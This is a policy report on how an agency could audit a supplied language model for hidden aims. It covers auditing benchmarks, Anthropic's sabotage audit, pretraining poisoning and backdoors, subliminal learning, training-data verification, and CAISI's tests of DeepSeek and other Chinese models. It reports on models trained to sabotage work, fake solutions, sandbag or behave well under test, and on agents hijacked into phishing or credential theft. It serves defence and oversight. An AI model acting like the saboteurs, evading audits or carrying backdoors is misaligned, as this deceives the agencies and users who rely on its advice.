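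Oak's password was the number of spaces used to indent the descriptions of its tools, so nobody who only chatted with the model could have come across it. Matsuoka points out more generally that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside another system. The agency should therefore audit the model with the same document search, standing instructions and file formats that its analysts will use.

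### AuditBench

Contests between human auditors are slow, and an auditor who has learned the answer can't repeat one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent to investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to what a foreign ministry would fear.

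The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour. They taught it with either sample conversations or fictional documents describing it, then used weaker or stronger training against confessing it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

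With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools were ones that fed the model many varied prompts, written by a helper model, in an unusual format:

- plain text for it to continue, with no chat formatting (58.0 per cent)
- conversations in which it had to write the user's message (53.2 per cent)
- replies whose opening words the auditor had already written (51.6 per cent)

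The interpretability tools did worse. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the agent scored 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with them than with chat alone. One tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent because the model began to report faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. In the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average across tools was 22.2 per cent.

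Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by giving the model openings to complete. In another case, the features pointed clearly to competitive programming problems, but the agent failed to work out that the model was faking solutions to impossible ones. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy.

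An agency may still need the weights, because the three best tools require control over the exact text that reaches the model. They count as black-box methods only because they look at nothing but outputs. The researchers gave the agent plain chat as its default because most APIs offer something similar. An agency that runs the model itself can use all three tools, but one with ordinary API access may achieve only the 35.5 per cent.

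The agent also found different behaviours with different tools. When it could read summaries from Petri, an automated program that tests models in long conversations, its overall success fell to 30.9 per cent. But it identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chatting alone. It identified a concern about animal welfare less often with Petri, in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 by chatting alone. This is a reason to run several audits separately and pool the results rather than hand everything to one investigator.

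### A rehearsal at Anthropic

Developers now run such audits before releasing models. Anthropic has done so for several versions of Claude since Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and it cites the results as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a light version of that audit would catch a model that did sabotage such work.

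One test used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three were trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. The auditing tool Petri held about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who normally takes part in such audits then had two hours to judge the results, and identified all five models correctly.

The automated part of the audit flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage and even statements of intent, but the software hid this evidence by averaging scores over thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An agency that receives an audit report from a supplier should therefore ask for the worst transcripts as well as the averages.

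The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the task was much easier than in the other contests. Treutlein and colleagues present the result as a check that the audit works in basic cases. It is little evidence of how the audit would perform on a model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test.

### Clean audits of real models

Marks told VentureBeat that a developer could one day have the best auditors available search its model for a hidden aim, and that "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". The contests give a rough idea of how much assurance. Suppose again that an agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a supplied model has a hidden aim, and that auditors never accuse a sound model. If an auditor who detects 58 per cent of hidden aims, as the best tool in AuditBench did, finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.2 per cent.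 If the auditor detects only 22.2 per cent, the average for the hardest group, it falls to 3.9 per cent.

Real audits are likely to be worth less than that. In all of these contests the auditors knew that someone had planted something, either in the model they were examining or in some of the models in the set. They therefore had reason to keep looking, and often knew what kind of thing to look for. An agency's auditors will usually examine a model with nothing hidden in it, and may stop sooner. The assumption about sound models is also generous. All 56 AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean one. In the sandbagging game, the auditors accused all three honest models in the first phase.

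The people who planted the flaws also belonged to the same small field as the auditors, and sometimes to the same team. The AuditBench researchers built both the models and the tools, and tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models. They warn that training a narrow behaviour into a finished model changes a small, readable part of it, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more gradually. Planting a flaw can also leave other traces. A mistake in the first training data made some models write the user's reply after their own, so the researchers had to retrain those models and repeat the experiments. A hostile developer could build in a slant from the start of training and use the same published tools to check its own model.

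An agency that has a model's weights can measure its auditors' error rate. It could train known slants into 20 copies of the model, mix them with untouched copies, and have auditors examine them all without knowing which are which. If the auditors caught all 20, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on their miss rate would be about 14 per cent, but only for the kinds of slant the agency planted. The agency could use the untouched copies to measure how often the auditors raise false alarms.

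## Experiments with training data and training records

The teams that solved Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had a sample of the model's training data as well as its weights. An agency with the same access could search the data for text that looks like a trigger, trace documents to their sources, and retrain the model without the suspect documents. It could also check whether the developer's stated recipe could have produced the finished model. The value of these checks depends on how much bad data an attacker needs and whether the developer has shown the agency the data it actually used.

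### How little poisoned data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. They ran each configuration three times. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

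Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-weight model, 0.1 per cent of the data would be 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

Real corpora can be much larger than the ones in this experiment. DeepSeek trained the base of its R1 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of Stanford CRFM's December 2025 index of developers' openness. The table shows what 250 documents amount to in each case. The last column assumes that an average document has 1,000 tokens and that a reader recognises a poisoned document on sight.

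| Corpus | Tokens | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-weight model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 144,000 |
| 13-billion-weight model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 3.1 million |
| DeepSeek's base model | 14.8 trillion | 0.0000028% | 177 million |

Reading the number of documents in the last row, at a minute each, would take about 1,700 people a year. A sample of a million documents would have a 1.7 per cent chance of including at least one of the 250. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough in a corpus 57 times larger than the largest one Souly and colleagues used, but even ten times as many would be very hard to find by reading.

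A program can search the whole corpus instead of a sample. This works well when the agency already has a candidate phrase, for example from a scan of the weights. Without one, the program has to flag whatever looks odd. If it wrongly flags one document in 100,000, staff would have to read 148,000 harmless documents to find 250 bad ones. Searching only the text that mentions the border dispute would shorten the list, but would miss a trigger planted in documents about something else.

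### Whether the poison lasts

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, but they did not put their models through realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run an attacker's command, survived and was more effective in larger models. At the lowest poisoning rate, about 500,000 tokens in 100 billion, it still sometimes worked in the largest model.

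General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one. The trigger could also be ordinary text produced by the victim's own machine, so an inspector who searches the data for strange strings could miss it.

A political slant may fade more than a backdoor does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes adding slanted public discussions to pre-training data and measuring how often the model preferred the favoured side. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens raised that rate from 55.3 to 73.9 per cent. After instruction training, the gap between the poisoned and clean models was 7.4 points, about 40 per cent of the original effect. Models with around a billion weights kept less than 15 per cent. This is somewhat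 reassuring for a foreign ministry, but the models were tiny by current standards, and Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size.

The figure of 250 is also not a general threshold. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 250 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of about 30,000 did not pass on a teacher model's bad behaviour, and between 750 and 3,000 passed it on only weakly and not in every run. The number an attacker needs seems to depend on the behaviour and the stage of training, so an agency cannot use a fixed number of suspicious documents as the cutoff for declaring a corpus safe.

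### Tracing a behaviour to its documents

If the agency has caught the model misbehaving, it can use data attribution methods to estimate how much each training example contributed to the output in question. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test of one such method on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5 per cent of them poisoned. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, the method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100 per cent precision. Like Kaneko's recovery method, it needs a known triggered input. A corpus with one bad example in 20 is also far easier to search than one with a bad document in every 59 million.

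Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of training example k on the model's behaviour at prompt q as

I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)].

B is a measure of the behaviour, θ is the finished model, θₖ is the model that would result from changing example k, and E averages over chance variation in training. The influence of example k depends on how the investigator measures the behaviour, whether "changing" means removing the example or giving it more weight, and how the model is then updated. In a small experiment where the researchers could calculate influence exactly, these choices still affected how the examples ranked. An agency that wants to know why a model recommends sanctions should therefore measure the probability of that recommendation. Many methods instead measure how well the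 model predicts a whole passage, which may identify different documents as influential.

Retraining gives a more direct answer. *TraceGuard* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, removes the suspect examples and retrains with the same settings and random seeds. Because removing any data changes a model somewhat, it compares the result with removing the same number of examples at random. In these tests, removing the suspect examples suppressed the backdoor nearly as well as removing every poisoned example, and random removal did not.

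An agency could have the resources to do this for a model that a contractor fine-tuned on 10,000 reports, but not for one trained on trillions of tokens. The agency must also be able to identify which examples are suspect.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and collect its replies to unrelated requests. They train a "student" model on those replies and ask it about the trait. In the best-known version, the replies were lists of numbers, and a filter removed everything else. The student still came to prefer the teacher's favourite animal, even though an inspector could read every line of that training data and find nothing about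 animals.

In the original experiments, traits passed from teacher to student when the two shared a base model. A preference for owls, for instance, did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason: if two models start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training one on the other's outputs moves it towards the other, whatever the outputs are about.

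Later work suggests that a shared base matters a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose starting weights and data they could vary. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated student, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, the share was 19 per cent and the median rise was under one point.

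Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues retrained all the weights and still saw the effect, though in a much smaller model. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect usually disappeared when the standing instructions differed between training and use. An agency that uses its own standing instructions may therefore have some accidental protection, but it shouldn't rely on it.

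The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. The student's training data contained neither women's names nor French. The student had the same base model as the teacher and learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

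This is a problem for anyone who inspects only text. In one of Tang and colleagues' set-ups, the student wrote its own training text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each token, so a copy of that text would contain nothing the teacher wrote. The agency therefore needs to know which models wrote or graded the training data, and whether any of them shares a base model with the supplied model.

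*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a preference can pass between model families through filtered training data. Teacher models favoured a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan while answering general questions, and filters then removed visible references to the target. Student models from other developers' families still picked up the preference when trained on the filtered answers. In one set of three models, success rates ranged from 6 to 96 per cent depending on the model and the target, while models trained on clean data scored zero.

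None of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably stopped the poisoning. One used a language model that was given exact details of how the poisoning worked and what it favoured, and another paraphrased every answer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing had destroyed the signal in earlier experiments, so whether paraphrasing works seems to depend on how the trait is encoded.

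The experiment raises less concern about pre-training than about fine-tuning. Nearly all the main datasets were entirely poisoned, the effect depended on the poisoned share, and the test involved naming favourites, which is quite different from advising a minister. But a contractor who generates a whole fine-tuning set with one slanted model would also produce a fully poisoned dataset. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the poisoning, but worked less well when a password triggered its effect. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such audits with records of where the data came from.

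### Proving which data the developer used

A dishonest developer could hand over a clean dataset and conceal the other data used to train the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to catch this, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer records the data and its order, the code and settings, the random seeds, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then tests whether these records are consistent with each other.

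The method starts by tying the training run to the dataset. The developer hashes every document, d₁ to dₐ, and hashes the results again with a short random number to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand).

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means joining the numbers end to end. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so a developer cannot easily invent another dataset afterwards that yields the same model.

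The verifier next checks what the model remembered at each stage. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a document d and a checkpoint W,

M(d, W) = (average loss on documents held out of training) − (loss on d).

A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and this effect gradually fades, so M should peak at the next checkpoint. If the peak is missing, the developer probably made up the checkpoint or skipped the documents. Testing 1 per cent of the documents this way takes about 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original training.

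When something looks wrong, the verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. They never match exactly, because hardware introduces small differences, so the verifier has to set a tolerance. Retraining takes much more compute than the memory test, so a verifier can do it for only a few segments.

On a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, these checks caught a developer who joined two training runs together, invented checkpoints between them, or left out part of the declared data. They also caught larger amounts of undeclared data, such as an extra 5 per cent of computer code in one segment. But Choi and colleagues say the method cannot detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, which produces its data during training and which developers often use to shape how an assistant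 answers. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, weights and code.

### Later methods

A verifier who can re-run only some of the training should choose the segments after the developer can no longer change them. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer hashes its checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data and publishes a single number that commits it to all of them. The verifier then re-runs segments chosen at random. The chance of hitting a false segment follows the same formula as the chance of finding a trigger with random prompts. If 1 per cent of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one, but the chance drops to about 3 per cent if only one segment in 10,000 is false.

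*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks training with little enough computation to cover far more of the run. The software records every update to the weights, with a fingerprint of the weights before and after and a hash of the data used. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. It also replays a random 1 per cent of updates on the developer's own machines. For a model with 2 billion weights, this slowed training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory. In tests it caught added, omitted and substituted data. A verifier can also use the finished record to check whether a particular document was in the training data.

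Replaying 1 per cent of training updates is enough to detect some small additions. If a developer secretly adds 250 documents to plant a backdoor and each falls in a different update, the chance of replaying at least one of those updates is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If the developer puts them all in five updates, the chance drops to about 5 per cent. This may weaken the backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same update.

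The fast version of this system relies on a small, deliberately scrambled program that signs the records on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify this program. That seems reasonable for the academic leaderboard they built the system for, but an agency should be more cautious if the developer has a state's resources. Secure hardware could perhaps sign the records instead, with the limits described earlier.

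Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement about secret data or weights without revealing them, and they would require neither the program nor the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can certify every training step on data the developer has committed to, and that the proofs for all the steps can be combined into a single certificate. Producing these proofs is slow, however. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network. At that speed, it would take half a year to prove a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. Fine-tuning through a small adapter is a more practical place to start, because most of the model stays fixed.

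Liang and colleagues use a less demanding proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main parts of the calculation took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. An agency could use this method to compare a stated training recipe with the finished model, since unusually good prediction of a text suggests that the model trained on it. But the proof covers only the texts the auditor chooses, so it does not establish what else was in the training data.

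Even a perfect proof of what data a model was trained on would not show that the data was clean. If an outsider planted 250 documents on public websites and the developer unknowingly collected them, the training record would list them accurately and pass every check. After an incident, investigators could search the record for the documents responsible.

### Provenance records and private data

A provenance record lists each document's source, the date the developer collected it and any processing it went through. A publisher or data contractor can sign a hash of the files it supplies, as a developer can for a finished model. Without some link between the records and the training run, a developer could keep perfect records for data it never used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes binding provenance records to a cryptographic proof of fine-tuning.

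Signatures work best for data with a known supplier. An agency could require them from a contractor who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand reports. Most web pages have no signature, and a signature on a page from a propaganda site would prove only that the site published it. The source and date of each page are still useful for searching the training data. For example, two hundred documents about a disputed town that appeared on new websites in the same week are worth checking, even if each one reads normally.

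Developers often refuse to hand over training data because it is valuable, personal or under licence. The data's owner could instead run the inspector's program and return only agreed results, such as how many documents contain a phrase. Casper and colleagues suggest this arrangement for weights. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this kind of work, including PySyft. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says that the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential.

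The agreement concerns research that will inform voluntary standards and does not oblige any developer to open its training data. During a remote inspection, the owner could also load a clean dataset just for the inspection, so the agency should compare the dataset's hash with a training record made earlier. The owner may also see the queries, and a hostile supplier would learn what the agency suspects from a search for the names of three border towns. Mixing in many irrelevant searches would partly hide those suspicions.

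### What suppliers disclose

Developers publish far less than any of these methods require. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in theory make statements about their data that others could verify, but tended to make general claims that nobody could check, especially about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek still disclosed little about its training data in late 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's assessment. It scored 4 out of 15 on the indicators for data acquisition and processing. It earned points for describing its synthetic data and the purpose of that data, and for explaining in general terms how and why it filters what it collects. It scored nothing on its main public datasets, the name of its web crawler, its licensed sources, or the people who wrote new examples and the instructions they received. An agency would need these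 details to trace a slant in post-training to whoever introduced it.

This index also awards its points for disclosure, and Stanford did not have to verify that the disclosures were true. DeepSeek states that it trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. It adds that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its own model may have learned indirectly. It does not identify the pages, so an agency worried about inherited traits could not examine them or test the effect of removing them.

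## Government and independent tests of DeepSeek and other released models

DeepSeek discloses little about its training data, but it publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can test its models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has tested them since 2025 and has also tested models from two other Chinese developers. Agencies in any country can read the results. Most of the tests measure how capable a model is or how easily an outsider can misuse it, which is only part of what an agency needs to know before taking the model's advice.

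### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models. The US models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public benchmarks and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance.

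The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. It was much smaller on general knowledge, where V3.1 scored 89.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, and GPT-5 scored 89.8. An agency that wants summaries of reports would therefore learn little from the overall ranking.

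CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Any censorship it found therefore came from the model, not a filter on DeepSeek's website. The results are useful to an agency that plans to run the same weights, provided it checks that it has the same files. They are less informative about DeepSeek's own service, which may add filters or run a different version.

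### Hijacking and jailbreaking

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. CAISI gave the models tools and ordinary office tasks in a simulated environment, then planted malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

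An agency can't tell from a ratio alone how often this happens. Ticong gives the rates for one task, in which the attacker tried to steal two-factor authentication codes. R1 attempted the theft in 37 per cent of tests and the US models in 4 per cent. If a hostile state got hidden instructions into three of the 300 reports a ministry summarises each week, then at those rates a model like R1 would follow about one a week, and a US model about one every two months. The ministry would need defences against hijacking with either model.

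Other evidence also suggests the difference is one of degree. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round.

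Jailbreaking is an attack by the user, who words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. This matters a great deal for a service open to the public, but less for a ministry whose only users are its own analysts, who are unlikely to ask for help with a cyberattack.

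### Chinese Communist Party narratives

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the US models. The security news site iHLS reports that there were 190 questions, on Chinese history and politics.

Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, while the US models did so in 2 to 3 per cent. If CAISI asked each question once, V3.1 would have repeated them in about 10 English answers and 23 Chinese ones, against 4 to 6 answers for a US model. Chance would be unlikely to explain the gap in Chinese, but it could easily produce the gap in English.

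The slant also varied between DeepSeek's models. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. R1-0528 also had the best security results of the three DeepSeek models, so an agency choosing among them on security alone would have picked the one with the strongest slant.

These figures come from 190 questions about China, and a model's score on them may not predict how fairly it would summarise a border dispute on another continent. CAISI used the US models as the baseline and did not report a matching test for American government narratives. A low score shows that a model seldom repeats the Chinese government's claims, so an agency outside the United States may want to test for the claims of several governments.

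### Why these findings are not evidence of a backdoor

CAISI's published key findings cover performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, political narratives and adoption. They include no result on backdoors, so they don't establish whether DeepSeek's models have one.

A model that is "easy to hijack" and "pushes CCP narratives" has not necessarily been sabotaged. A model is easy to hijack when it fails to separate its user's instructions from the text it is reading. The developer need not have wanted this weakness and gains no special advantage from it, because anyone who can put text in front of the model can exploit it, whereas a backdoor is useful only to someone who knows its trigger. A political slant shows up on ordinary questions, without an attacker, and could come from the training data, deliberate post-training or the law where the developer operates.

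A result on one of these problems is therefore weak evidence about the others. A developer that planted a backdoor would have good reason to make the model resist other people's attacks and answer questions about Tiananmen Square neutrally. A careless developer with no hidden aims could release a model that anyone can hijack.

The remedies differ too. A ministry can reduce hijacking by removing hidden text from documents and not letting the model send emails. It can deal with a known slant by not using the model for certain subjects or by comparing its answers with another model's. If it found a planted backdoor, it would have to stop using the model, because it could not know whether there were others.

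In practice, hijacking may be the more immediate danger because it does not require compromising the model beforehand. An attacker who can get a sentence into a foreign communiqué can instruct the model to recommend waiting. However, staff can later find that instruction in the document, whereas the trigger for a compromised model could be an ordinary phrase that nobody would notice.

### What CAISI measured in later models

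CAISI has not repeated the full set of tests on later models. The table shows what five evaluations published up to July 2026 measured. In September 2026 CAISI also published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Model | Published | Capability | Cost | Hijacking | Jailbreaks and refusals | CCP narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
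| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only | No | No | Cyber refusals only | No |

None of the five reports a result on backdoors.

CAISI tested **Kimi K2 Thinking**, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight capability benchmarks and asked it political questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but only 7 per cent in English and minimal shares in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry that tested the model only in English would miss most of the slant affecting its analysts who work in Chinese. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these percentages are not comparable with the September ones.

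CAISI (2026) found that **DeepSeek V4 Pro** was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading US models. The evaluation used nine benchmarks and dropped the security tests and political questions. An agency that had rejected DeepSeek in 2025 because of hijacking or censorship could not tell from the results whether the new model was better in those respects.

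**GLM-5.2**, from the Beijing company Z.ai, received the most detailed security testing of the 2026 models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators placed the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. They tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, chose the one that worked best for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, and ran it on new scenarios. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

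The evaluators also used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, because developers can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. GLM-5.2 resisted these new attacks longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed US ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. Even so, the results show that not all Chinese models share the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models.

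The jailbreaking results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI notes that anyone who runs the weights can remove the safeguards. Similarly, anyone else who can alter an agency's copy of the model can remove any behaviour the agency relies on.

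CAISI used its own servers to run a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai also appears to use for its customers. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up worked. It warns that tests through Z.ai's API could give different results, especially on security.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested **Kimi K3**, Moonshot's next major model, and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) covers only cyber capability. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they call the results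 preliminary.

A cyber evaluation of this kind measures what an attacker could do with the model. A ministry mainly wants to know how relying on the model could harm it, so it would learn more from the hijacking tests on GLM-5.2 or the political questions put to Kimi K2 Thinking.

Other organisations' tests of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, have had a similar emphasis. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers a test by the security firm Irregular, in which the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage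 attacks at least once. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. The second result is more useful to an agency, because a model that ignores instructions may also ignore a rule to cite its sources or present both sides.

### Objections to CAISI's methods

One objection is that CAISI chose benchmarks on which American models do well. It did test mainly coding, cybersecurity, science and mathematics, and it left out most of the work a foreign ministry would want done. CAISI replies that, for V4 Pro, it fixed the benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. The choice of benchmarks clearly affects the outcome. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's, which included tests DeepSeek could not have trained on, it was closer to a US model released eight months earlier.

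Cheating could also have distorted the scores. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent and V3.1 scored 40 per cent. In a search of CAISI's records, Hamin and Edelman found three cases of GPT-5 solving a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, and none for DeepSeek's R1 models. Even if all three cases counted towards GPT-5's score and each involved a different challenge, they would account for at most 7.5 points of the 33.5-point gap.

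The cost comparison is harder to defend as a guide for buyers. CAISI reported in 2025 that a US model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. A different model beat V3.1 on nearly every benchmark, so a reader who sees only the headlines could think that a single US model was both much better and much cheaper. iHLS notes that the report matched models by performance, not size, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says that the report acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

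In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI explained its choice of reference model more fully. It excluded US models that performed much worse or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. That result counts against the suspicion that CAISI designs its comparisons so that American models win. But the figures are based on the prices developers charge per token, so an agency can't tell from them what it would cost to run the weights on its own machines.

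The choice of US models affects the security comparison as well. Most agencies can't get the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the realistic American alternative for on-premises use in 2025 was gpt-oss. The headline figures do not show its results separately. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the closed US models also had their developers' filters, while the Chinese models had none. CAISI explains that an organisation running the weights itself would normally have no such filters. This is a fair comparison of what a buyer gets, but an agency could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

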